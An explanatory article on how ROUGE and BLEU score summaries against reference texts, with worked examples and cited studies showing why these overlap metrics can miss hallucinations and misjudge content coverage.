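# Why ROUGE and BLEU Can Disagree with Human Judgements of Hallucination and Content Recovery in Summaries

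## What is compared with what when a summary is scored

Automatic summarisation uses computer programs to turn a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. The long text, called the source article, may be a news report, a scientific paper or a set of documents on one subject. The program, called the system, is now usually a large language model. Some systems were trained on examples of the task, while others are only given an instruction to summarise.

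An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source article, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Copied text may mislead out of context, but it does appear in the article. A system that rewords can also add content that the article does not support, which is usually called hallucination. A summary may also leave out important content. Its content recovery, or coverage, is how much of the article's important content it conveys.

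A person can check a summary for hallucinations and missing content by reading it beside the article, but this takes time. To save time, researchers since the early 2000s have relied on programs that count the words and word sequences a system's summary shares with a reference summary, which a person writes by hand from the same article. The best-known of these overlap metrics are ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), made for summaries, and BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), made for machine translation. Neither calculation uses the source article.

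### Precision and recall

Overlap metrics build on two fractions. Recall is the share of the reference summary's words that also occur in the system's summary. Precision is the share of the system summary's words that also occur in the reference. Take an invented news item:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library in June, because repairs to its roof would cost $2 million. The high school will take the library's books.

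Suppose an editor's reference summary is "The council will close the library in June", which has eight words. Three systems might produce the following.

| System summary | Precision | Recall | What a reader of the article finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the library. | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 | Nothing false; date and reason missing |
| The council will close the library and the museum in June. | 8/11 = 0.73 | 8/8 = 1.00 | The museum is a hallucination; reason missing |
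| With roof repairs priced at $2 million, councillors voted to shut Elm Street library. | 1/14 = 0.07 | 1/8 = 0.13 | Nothing false; reason present, date missing |

Each word can match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so the third "the" in the museum summary doesn't count. The only summary with an invented fact has perfect recall. The summary that explains the closure shares only one word, "library", with the reference and scores lowest on both fractions.

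ROUGE began as a recall measure and BLEU as a precision measure, a contrast Lin drew in *ROUGE*, which introduced the ROUGE software in 2004. Extra words can raise recall and can never lower it, so a system can gain by writing more. Precision instead favours concise summaries, even where they miss relevant details, as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out. ROUGE can also combine recall and precision into one score.

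### Two pairs of texts

The last column of the table comes from a different comparison. ROUGE and BLEU compare the system's summary with a reference summary, whereas someone looking for hallucinations or missing content compares it with the source article. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, write *x* for the source, *y* for the reference and *ŷ* for the system's summary, and group automatic scores partly by which of these they take as input. Because overlap scores are computed from *ŷ* and *y* alone, they can carry information about hallucination only to the extent that *y* is a good stand-in for *x*.

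Each pair has its own precision and recall, so a score for one pair is easily mistaken for a score for the other. Precision against the source article would be the share of the summary's statements that the article supports, and recall would be the share of the article's important content that the summary conveys. In the library example, a ROUGE recall of 0.75 means only that a summary contains three quarters of the words in one editor's sentence, though it looks like recall against the article.

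Human judges do not always read the article either. Dai and colleagues found that studies often give them a reference summary instead to save money, since it is much shorter. They cite 2023 work by Liu and others in which reference-based metrics generally agreed better with judges who had used a reference summary, and could correlate negatively with judges who had not. Agreement with human judgement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which text the judges were given.

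### From overlap to quality

The case for scoring summaries by overlap starts from the assumption that a system's summary is better the closer it is to one written by a human professional. Lin and Hovy took this assumption from BLEU in their 2003 paper, *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*. Moving from this assumption to a claim about content requires three premises.

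1. The reference summary contains the right content, and only content that the source article supports.
2. Shared words indicate shared content.
3. A difference in score between two systems reflects a difference in content, and not in style, length or training.

The usual conclusion is that the higher-scoring system is the better summariser.

The library example shows how the first premise could fail. The editor left out the cost of the roof, so a system that reports it loses precision. If the editor had added from memory that the library opened in 1931, every system that kept to the article would have lost recall. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) raises a more general objection in *NLG Evaluation*. Language models can now sometimes write better than people, and Reiter argues that once we expect them to, it makes no sense to score their text by comparing it with a human's.

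As for the second premise, the roof summary reports the same event in different words. A summary can also reuse the reference's words and report the opposite. "The council will not close the library in June" has all eight words of the reference and a precision of 8/9. A defender of overlap scoring can accept all this and reply that the score of a single summary doesn't need to be right, because researchers compare systems by their averages over hundreds of articles. If synonyms and odd references lower every system's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

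That reply depends mostly on the third premise, because the losses have to fall evenly across systems. They may not if one system has learned the length and phrasing of a dataset's reference summaries by training on them, while another has only been instructed to summarise. The second will then share fewer words with the references even if it picks the same content. A 2022 comparison of news summaries by Goyal and others, which Dai and colleagues cite, fits that pattern. GPT-3, a language model working from instructions, scored much lower on automatic metrics than the best systems trained on the task, yet people preferred its summaries.

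All three premises are empirical claims, and each needs its own test. Testing the premise about references means comparing reference summaries with their articles, and testing the premise about words means scoring texts whose meaning is known in advance. Testing the premise about differences between systems means ranking the same systems twice, once by overlap and once by people who have read the source.

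Researchers have concluded that one system is better than another from very small differences in score. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed a new system and tested it on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles. On average, the best system in a paper led the next by 0.49 points on a 100-point scale of ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. If the reference and the system's summary each have 50 words, half a point is a quarter of a matching word per summary.

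Summaries with large errors can also score well. Reiter's 2022 blog post *Why is ROUGE so popular?* describes a master's student whose project compared several popular summarisation models. The summaries were full of hallucinations, which were unacceptable for the intended use. The student found this hard to accept because the ROUGE scores were good, and every summarisation paper the student had read used ROUGE. This is one anecdote, but the student's reasoning was the same as that in the published papers.

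### Why overlap scoring spread

The main alternative to automatic scoring was judging summaries by hand, which took too long for developers to repeat after each change to a program. In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a yearly evaluation of summarisation systems, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Lin estimated that judging summaries by hand on that scale, for coverage and a few questions of language quality, would take more than 3,000 hours.

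Unlike a word count, which gives the same result every time, the human scores were not very stable. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2002), Lin and Hovy reported low agreement between the people who judged the DUC 2001 summaries. In 18% of the single-document data, the same judge had given more than one score to the same pair of summaries.

At DUC, assessors compared each system's summary with a human-written model summary, which was divided into units of a sentence or a clause. For each unit, they marked the parts of the system's summary that shared its content and judged whether those parts expressed all, most, some or hardly any of it. The coverage score was the share of units with a match, multiplied by a completeness factor between 0 and 1. For example, if three out of four units had matches and each was half complete, the score was 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375.

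Lin and Hovy then ranked the DUC 2001 entries by these scores and by automatic ones. On single-document summaries, BLEU in its original form had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the assessors' scores when using one reference summary and 0.82 when using three, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. A plain recall count of single words, excluding very common words such as "the", had correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across tasks. The following year, Lin tested 17 variants of ROUGE on three years of DUC data. For the single-document summaries of 2002, ROUGE-1 correlated with the assessors' scores at 0.98, and ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, at 0.99. Correlations were weaker for summaries of several documents at once. On the 100-word summaries of 2001, ROUGE-1 with one reference had a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.86 when common words were excluded.

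The DUC assessors compared each system's summary with one human-written summary, the same pair of texts that ROUGE uses. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that counting words can replace a person who compares a summary with a reference, but they are almost no evidence of what a reader would have found by checking the summary against the source article.

Hallucination was hardly an issue at DUC, because most systems were extractive, and a system that copies sentences from its source has little opportunity to invent content. The organisers had expected participants to move quickly to writing new sentences. *DUC in context* (2007), a review of the evaluations from 2001 to 2006, reports that this did not generally happen except in very short summaries.

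Some of the agreement may also have come from easy distinctions. The 14 entries in the single-document BLEU comparison included two human writers and one simple baseline program. *DUC in context* reports that, over the years of DUC, most human summaries were clearly better than most automatic ones, while most automatic ones did not differ significantly from each other. A metric can correlate highly with human judgements on such a set by ranking the best and worst entries correctly.

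### How common it is now

According to Reiter, by 2010 the field expected summarisation papers to use ROUGE and translation papers to use BLEU. His blog post cites a count by Gehrmann and others, in which every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE.

Later counts are lower but still high. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found ROUGE in 79% of summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024. BERTScore was next with 44%. It also compares the summary with a reference, but it uses numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can earn credit. Both percentages slightly understate how common it is to use these metrics when evaluating systems, because some of the papers ran no systems.

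The newest and largest survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, 22% of them on summarisation. Their evaluation methods were extracted with language models. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. Language models served as judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%. Many of these model judges need no reference summary; in the papers that Casola and colleagues examined, two thirds of the uses did without one. The model judges have mostly not replaced the older metrics. ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate the automatic evaluation of summaries, and BLEU is still common.

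Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and trace part of it to the datasets, which typically supply one reference text per item and so make overlap the quickest measure to compute. Meanwhile, human evaluations of summaries have moved from fluency towards omissions and factual accuracy, so the metric scores and human ratings in a paper may now concern quite different properties. In a random sample of 50 papers that used automatic metrics, two annotators found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric stated what quality it measured.

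## How ROUGE and BLEU count matching words

The word sequences that ROUGE and BLEU count are called n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words: a unigram is one word and a bigram is two. To see what such a count rewards, suppose that a court has turned down a request to bring back a travel ban, and that an editor sums up the news report in ten words:

> the court rejected the request to reinstate the travel ban

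Three systems summarise the same report:

- A: "the court approved the request to reinstate the travel ban"
- B: "judges refused to bring back the restrictions on entry"
- C: "the vice president said the judge made the wrong decision"

Summary A states the opposite of what happened, and B is correct. C repeats a reaction mentioned in the report but leaves out what the court decided.

### The ROUGE formulas

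ROUGE-N is a family of scores, one for each length of n-gram. Its original form is recall, with n-grams in place of single words:

> ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

Dividing the same count by the number of n-grams in the summary gives precision. Papers now commonly report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and stays low if either of them is low:

> F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

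Summary A and the reference have ten words each and differ in one. Nine words match, so ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Each text has nine bigrams. The wrong word, "approved", appears in two of Summary A's bigrams, "court approved" and "approved the", so the other seven match and ROUGE-2 is 7/9, or 0.78.

Summary B has nine words, and only "to" and "the" match. Its precision is 2/9 and its recall is 2/10, giving an F1 of 4/19, or about 0.21. It shares no bigram with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.

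ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. Recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the same length divided by the length of the summary. For A, the series has nine words because it can skip over "approved", so ROUGE-L is again 0.90.

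Lin used the reference "police killed the gunman" to show why word order is useful in scoring summaries. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one bigram with the reference. The first scores 0.75 on ROUGE-L, while the second, which makes the gunman the killer, scores 0.50.

### The BLEU formula

BLEU uses precision only. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, who introduced the metric in *BLEU* (2002), clipped the count of repeated words, as in the library example. Clipping lowers the precision of the translation "the the the the the the the" against "The cat is on the mat" from 7/7 to 2/7.

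BLEU-4, the usual version, uses the clipped precision for runs of one, two, three and four words. For summary A these are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. BLEU combines them with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. The product is 1/4, so the mean is about 0.71. Papineni and colleagues chose a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer, so an ordinary average would give the long runs little influence.

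Precision alone would favour very short texts. The two-word translation "of the" can have perfect precision for both its words and its one bigram. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, which depends on the length of the system's text (c) and of the reference (r):

> brevity penalty = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

A is as long as the reference, so its brevity penalty is 1, which leaves the score unchanged. B is one word shorter, so its penalty is 0.89. BLEU has no separate penalty for summaries that are too long, because extra words already lower precision.

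A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero. B and C share no bigram with the reference, so BLEU is 0 for both. Papineni and colleagues expected a score of zero to be extremely rare, because they add up the counts for all the sentences in a test before dividing. Programs that score short texts one at a time often use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small numbers.

| Summary | What it tells the reader | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
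|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The opposite of the ruling | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| B | The ruling, in other words | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C | A reaction, without the ruling | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

### Why the false summary scores highest

Both metrics put the false summary, A, far ahead, and two of the ROUGE scores put C above the correct summary, B. All of C's matches come from "the", which occurs three times in each text, and every matched word counts equally, whether it is "the" or "ban". The ROUGE software can leave out very common words, but B and C then both score 0, while A still matches five of the six remaining words.

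If A had "refused" instead of "approved", it would be correct, but every score in its row would stay the same. Neither word is in the reference, so ROUGE and BLEU count a synonym of "rejected" and its opposite equally as mismatches.

A single wrong word also lowers the score only slightly, and by less in longer summaries. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail average about 55 words, according to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022). In a summary of that length, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by less than two points out of 100, even if it reverses the main claim.

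Rewording lowers the score far more. People who summarise the same text often word the same content differently, and Casola and colleagues measured how this affects the score. They took three collections in which each document has several human-written summaries, and scored each summary against the others for the same document. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100. Some of the shortfall must come from differences in content as well as wording. Still, these scores are low for the kind of text that overlap metrics treat as the standard of quality.

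*LLM-ReSum* (2026) argues that overlap metrics now underrate language models' summaries in most fields, because these models mainly reword. It makes an exception for legal and patent texts, where changing a term can alter the legal meaning or the scope of a patent claim. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* associates ROUGE with tasks whose reference texts have a set length, style and vocabulary. Rewarding exact wording makes more sense in such cases, but counting matching words still gives no extra weight to the terms that matter. Summary A, for example, gets a court ruling wrong and loses a tenth of its ROUGE-1 score for the error.

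### How length moves the scores

Extra words can raise recall but lower precision, so F1 combines the two, though it can hide which one is low. Suppose a system writes only "the court rejected the request". All five words appear in the ten-word reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.50. Another system writes out the whole reference and adds ten invented words, "and the president fired the judge who wrote the opinion". Its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.50, so both systems have an F1 of 0.67.

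F1 is 0.67 for both summaries, although the first leaves out what the request was about and the second reports a dismissal that never happened. BLEU is 0.37 for the first summary, because it is short and incurs the brevity penalty, and 0.46 for the second.

Researchers who summarised single sentences adopted F1 in part to make systems with different output lengths comparable, but it does not fully do so. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a program that writes headlines by copying the first words of its input. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 was highest when the program copied about 18 words, 4.2 points higher than when it copied the customary eight. The program was no better at choosing content and had only copied more words. The gain is more than eight times the average lead of the best system in the papers that Deutsch, Dror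 and Roth surveyed, though those papers dealt with longer news summaries.

Systems can also get similar scores with summaries of very different lengths. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* compared recent systems on CNN/DailyMail and found that GSum and GLOBAL had very similar ROUGE-1 F1, although GSum's summaries were around 40% longer. All the systems it compared produced longer summaries than the human-written references. The paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality. The headline study would also report average length, and would compare only systems whose outputs are about equally long.

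### Several references

With a second reference, a summary can get credit for a second way of saying the same thing. Suppose another editor sums up the ruling as "judges refused to bring back the restrictions on travel". Summary B differs from this reference by only one word, so its ROUGE-1 F1 against it is 0.89.

B's overall score depends on whether ROUGE takes the best score across the two references or the average, both of which Casola and colleagues note are possible. Taking the best raises B's score from 0.21 to 0.89, and averaging raises it to 0.55. A scores 0.90 with the best and 0.61 with the average, so the false summary still scores higher on ROUGE-1, even though one reference almost repeats the correct summary.

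When there are several references, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any of them contains it, clips its count at the most times it appears in any single reference, and bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the summary. Adding the second reference, a single sentence, raises B's BLEU from 0 to 0.86, the highest of the three, while A's stays at 0.71.

Papineni and colleagues said they left recall out of BLEU because it uses several reference translations together. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", a system would recall the most words by writing "I always invariably perpetually do", which is a bad translation. ROUGE avoids this by comparing the summary with one reference at a time.

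A BLEU score depends on the number of references, since more references mean more chances of a match. In the 2002 paper, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. The systems' ranking did not change when the researchers used one reference per story, picked at random from the four. They suggested that a large test might therefore need only one reference per text, provided the references did not all come from the same translator.

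### Shared words and shared information

The travel-ban sentences show that summaries can match a reference in words but not content, or in content but not words, but one constructed example can't show how often this happens. Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined the matches behind real scores. In one of their examples, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". The summary "Nadal lost to Federer" gives the same result, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" only has the same topic. Both summaries share only the two names with the reference.

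They studied ROUGE-1 together with BERTScore, which uses a language model, BERT, to represent each word in context as numbers. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Matching each reference word to a summary word gives recall, and matching each summary word to a reference word gives precision. Because every word gets a match, both synonyms and wrong words can earn credit.

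Both scores are sums over pairs of words, one from the reference and one from the summary. Deutsch and Roth could therefore check whether the two words in each pair belonged to phrases that express the same information. They used summaries from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC, where 58 systems had summarised 48 sets of about ten documents each. Trained annotators had marked every phrase in these summaries and in the four references per set with the unit of information it expressed, so phrases with the same mark expressed the same information.

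On average, pairs with the same mark made up 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore. The 25% is an upper limit because, when a word could pair with several occurrences of itself, the researchers chose the pairing that gave the highest share. Shared information accounted for more than half of the ROUGE score in only 4% of the summaries.

They then sorted the matches by grammar. This needs no annotators, so they could include CNN/DailyMail. Matching nouns, names, verbs, numbers and similar words counted as signs of a shared topic. A match counted as information only if a verb matched together with its subject, its object or both. In summary A, for instance, "reinstate" and "ban" count as information because the verb and its object both match. "Court" counts only towards the topic because its verb does not match.

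| Share of the score from | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6% | 75.0% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Very common words | 54.6% | 48.4% | 32.4% | 28.7% |
| Information | 2.2% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 3.2% |

The shares overlap, since "the" in "the travel ban" is both a common word and part of a noun phrase.

The bottom row of the table overstates the case. As Deutsch and Roth acknowledge, the test misses information given without a verb, as in "the Turkish journalist". It also misses pairs such as "Reese ran" and "Reese sprinted", because ROUGE does not match the two verbs. The annotators' marks don't depend on grammar in this way, so their figure of 25% is the better estimate. That figure still comes from the output of particular systems, and a system that conveyed more of the reference's content would probably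 have a higher share of informative matches.

With those reservations, the results are strong evidence against the premise that shared words indicate shared content. Shared words mostly indicate a shared topic, and a summary that hallucinates about the right people and places is usually still on topic.

Deutsch and Roth also suggest why such a score can still agree with human ratings. They recalculated ROUGE on the TAC summaries using only noun phrases, which show what a text is about but almost nothing about what happened. Its correlation with ratings of whole systems fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. A score based on topic overlap could therefore follow the ratings closely on those data.

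The evidence that longer n-grams solve this problem is weak, even though a bigram such as "court rejected" conveys more than either word alone. Across the TAC summaries, ROUGE-2 correlated with the annotators' count of shared information at 0.58, and ROUGE-1 at 0.59. Deutsch and Roth also tested ten other metrics, and nine of them correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 than with the annotators' count, by at least 0.12.

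The exception was QAEval, which turns each noun phrase of the reference into a question and looks for the answer in the summary. Shared information explained 42% of its score. However, QAEval still uses the reference as its standard.

### Software and settings

The formulas don't specify what counts as a word, whether capital letters matter, or whether "judge" matches "judges", so these choices depend on the program. For ROUGE-L, some programs treat a whole summary as one sentence, while others compare summaries sentence by sentence.

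The way a program splits text into words, called tokenisation, can change the ROUGE score. Suppose summary A ended in "travel-ban". A program that splits words at hyphens would still give it a ROUGE-1 of 0.90. One that keeps "travel-ban" whole would find seven matches among nine words, for an F1 of 0.74.

*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reports a larger difference. Glosses are written labels for signs, and some end in an asterisk, as in "HAMBURG1*". The paper scored one pair of gloss sentences twice with SacreBLEU, a standard program for BLEU. The score was 25.6 out of 100 with the default setting and 10.2 with tokenisation switched off. The default setting had split off the asterisks and counted them as separate words, so three of the seven matching "words" were asterisks.

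Smoothing also changes BLEU scores. By default, SacreBLEU counts the first n-gram length without a match as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth. Summary B then has a BLEU of about 0.05 instead of 0, and Summary C has about 0.06. These smoothed scores are based on almost no evidence, and they rank C, which leaves out the ruling, above B, which is correct.

Researchers do not all compute BLEU with the same settings. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), which introduced SacreBLEU, found that differences in settings often changed BLEU by much more than the gains reported for new methods. It recommended that researchers leave tokenisation to the metric's own program and report their settings, which SacreBLEU prints in a line with the score.

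*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors often copied earlier scores into their tables without knowing how the earlier researchers had processed the text. To show how processing can change a score, the reviewers applied two common processing steps to the same translations, and BLEU rose by several points.

In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. Many also used nonstandard packages with errors that produced wrong scores.

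These differences are most misleading when a paper compares its own scores with scores copied from elsewhere. If one team scores every system with the same program, much of the effect is the same for every system.

### What averaging can correct

The defence that errors even out over many texts goes back to Papineni and colleagues, who designed BLEU and wrote that "quantity leads to quality". They give the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references have "economy of East Asia", and so loses heavily on the longer n-grams. They expected such effects to cancel out, partly because the references come from several translators with different styles.

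Averaging scores over many articles reduces random error but not bias. One can think of the score of a single summary as the sum of three parts: a part that reflects its content, a bias that affects all summaries by that system, and a random error that differs from one article to the next. Averaging divides the typical random error by the square root of the number of articles, so over 10,000 articles a typical error of 10 points falls to 0.1 points, while a bias of two points stays the same.

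Averaging scores over many articles evens out chance differences in word choice, such as a synonym that matches the reference in one article but not in another. But a system that always writes like summary B, correctly and in its own words, loses points on nearly every article. It will score lower than a system that follows the references' phrasing and sometimes gets the verb wrong, and the gap between their averages will be about as large after 10,000 articles as after 100.

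Significance tests don't detect this bias either. Papineni and colleagues divided their 500 test sentences into 20 blocks and showed that even the small gap between two of their systems, which scored 0.081 and 0.090, was very unlikely to be due to chance. Human judges also slightly preferred the higher-scoring system, so in that case the gap was informative. But the test would have given the same result if the gap had been due entirely to phrasing.

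*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates bias and random error separately. Human ratings vary so much that a small human evaluation can easily favour the wrong system, while a metric with little random error and a small bias may favour the right one. In machine translation, BERTScore was as accurate at identifying the better of two systems as 600 human judgements per system. BLEU ranked the wrong system higher in 14.1% of pairs, and bias alone would have produced an error rate of 12.7%.

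For summaries, Wei and Jia used SummEval, which contains 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries from 17 systems and ratings by three experts. They compared every pair of systems by ROUGE-4, which counts matching runs of four words, and by the experts' average ratings, and repeated this on 10,000 random resamplings of the data. The two methods ranked the pair differently in 29.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Wei and Jia estimated that this rate would still be 29.4% with unlimited summaries and no random error in the ratings.

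The experts rated coherence and fluency as well as content, so part of that bias concerns qualities that word counts were unlikely to capture. But nearly all of the error was bias, so a larger test set would hardly have reduced it.

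## Hallucination as lack of support in the source article

Checking a summary for hallucination is a narrower task than rating it as SummEval does, because it means comparing each statement with the source article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), annotators did this for 2,500 one-sentence news summaries. They counted any unsupported part of a summary as a hallucination, but not rewording or anything a reader can infer from the article.

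### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

One of the articles they use is the BBC's *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, from 2015. Goldsmith, a member of Parliament, had won 70% of the votes in his party's contest. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and reports that Boris Johnson, the mayor at the time, would step down in 2016. The reference summary is the BBC's opening sentence, which the dataset separates from the rest of the article: "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ..."

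Five systems summarised the article. In the table, "[unsupported]" follows each claim that the article does not support. The scores are F1 on a 100-point scale.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 | Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election. |
| TConvS2S | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.5 | Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith [unsupported] has been chosen to stand in the London mayoral election. |
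| PtGen | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 | UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith [unsupported] has been elected as the new mayor of London [unsupported] to elect a new Conservative MP [unsupported]. |
| GPT-Tuned | 42.4 | 25.8 | 36.4 | Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's [unsupported] bid to become Labour's candidate [unsupported] in the 2016 [unsupported] London mayoral election. |
| TranS2S | 35.3 | 12.5 | 23.5 | Former London mayor Sadiq Khan [unsupported] has been chosen as the candidate to be the next mayor of London. |

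An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, TranS2S calls Khan a former mayor. The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but not that Khan ever held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article, such as the name "Nigel" or the year 2016.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) uses a different distinction, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. For example, if an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China, a summary that reports Chinese clinical trials contains an extrinsic one.

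The two definitions differ when a summary combines material from the article in a way that the article neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States but never connects them. A journalist who knows the connection might write "President Obama" in the summary. Maynez and colleagues give this as an example of an intrinsic hallucination, but it is extrinsic under the survey's definition. It is a hallucination under both definitions, so the choice of definition affects the number of each kind but not the total.

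### Faithfulness and factuality

"President Obama" may still be true. A summary is faithful if the source article supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. In the mayoral summary, "2016" is factual but unfaithful. If the BBC had got the vote share wrong, a summary that repeated its figure would be faithful but not factual. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which removes this distinction.

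Both examples could be judged either way, depending on how much a reader may infer. The BBC article says that Johnson will step down "next year", so anyone who knows that it appeared in 2015 can work out the year of the election. But the text given to the systems and annotators does not include the publication date. Whether "2016" is a hallucination therefore depends on whether that date counts as part of the source article. The judgement on "President Obama" depends on how much background knowledge an annotator may use. Studies need to tell annotators how to treat such cases, because the definition does not settle them.

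Researchers also disagree about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they make the summary better, because people naturally draw on what they know when they write summaries. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are more cautious, because a reader cannot verify such additions from the source. A true addition may help a reader who wants to understand the news, but it misleads one who wants to know what a particular document contains.

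Even programs that read the article have difficulty telling true additions from false ones. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,336 summaries. About a third have no hallucinations, and the rest have an added description, true or false, of something the summary mentions. For instance, a summary about Belfast could call it "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America" when the article says neither. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, had to sort the summaries into these three groups. It achieved an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing, and 0.50 with the best method of looking up facts. The true additions caused most of the difficulty.

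### Why overlap with a reference misses both kinds

If the BBC had added a sentence to the body of its article giving the year as 2016, "2016" would no longer be a hallucination in GPT-Tuned's summary. Every score in the table would stay the same, though, because the formula doesn't use the article. No cut-off on the score could therefore separate the hallucinated "2016" from the supported one.

An overlap score can reflect hallucination only through the summary's overlap with the reference. Small changes to BertS2S's summary, which the article fully supports, show that this overlap is an unreliable measure of hallucination.

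| Change to the summary | Relation to the article | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Supported | 66.7 |
| Add "2016" before "London" | True, but not stated | 71.4 |
| Add "2012" before "London" | False, and not stated | 64.3 |
| Add "after winning 70% of votes" at the end | Supported | 56.3 |
| Add "after winning 90% of votes" at the end | Contradicted | 56.3 |
| Replace "Zac Goldsmith" with "Boris Johnson" | Contradicted | 51.9 |

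Adding the unsupported year raises the score because the year is in the reference. Adding either the correct or the incorrect vote share lowers the score by the same amount, because neither is in the reference. Even the version with the wrong candidate scores higher than TConvS2S's summary, which has the right one.

Invented content can also match the reference directly. The published scores for the five summaries are consistent with a ROUGE program that reduces words to their stems, so that "mayor" matches "mayoral". With stemming, TranS2S's summary shares two bigrams with the reference, "has been" and "London mayor", and the second comes from the false description of Khan.

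Comparing meanings instead of exact words does not solve the problem if the comparison is still with the reference. *SUMMVIS* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) presents a CNN/DailyMail article whose reference summary names a Timothy Winslow, a name that does not appear in the article. One system wrote "man", which was correct, and another invented the name David Wheeler. When BERTScore compared these summaries with the reference, the best match for "man" had a similarity of 0.21, while "David" and "Wheeler" each had 0.28. A third system invented the name Don McCullagh, whose two words had similarities of 0.34 and 0.31. Invented names don't always score higher, since a fourth system's had negative similarities, but none of these scores depends on whether the name is in the article.

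### A human check of 500 BBC articles

These examples show that overlap can miss hallucinations, but a metric could still be useful if such cases were rare. Maynez and colleagues tested this on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles in which the reference summary for each article is the one-sentence introduction written by the journalist. They randomly sampled 500 articles from its test set.

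Four systems, all trained on XSum, summarised each article:

- PtGen, a recurrent neural network that can copy words from the article
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics
- TranS2S, a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained from scratch
- BertS2S, which has the same design as TranS2S but starts from BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of other text

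The researchers left GPT-Tuned out of the human evaluation because of its poor automatic scores, including an average ROUGE-1 of 21.8, so nobody measured how faithful it was.

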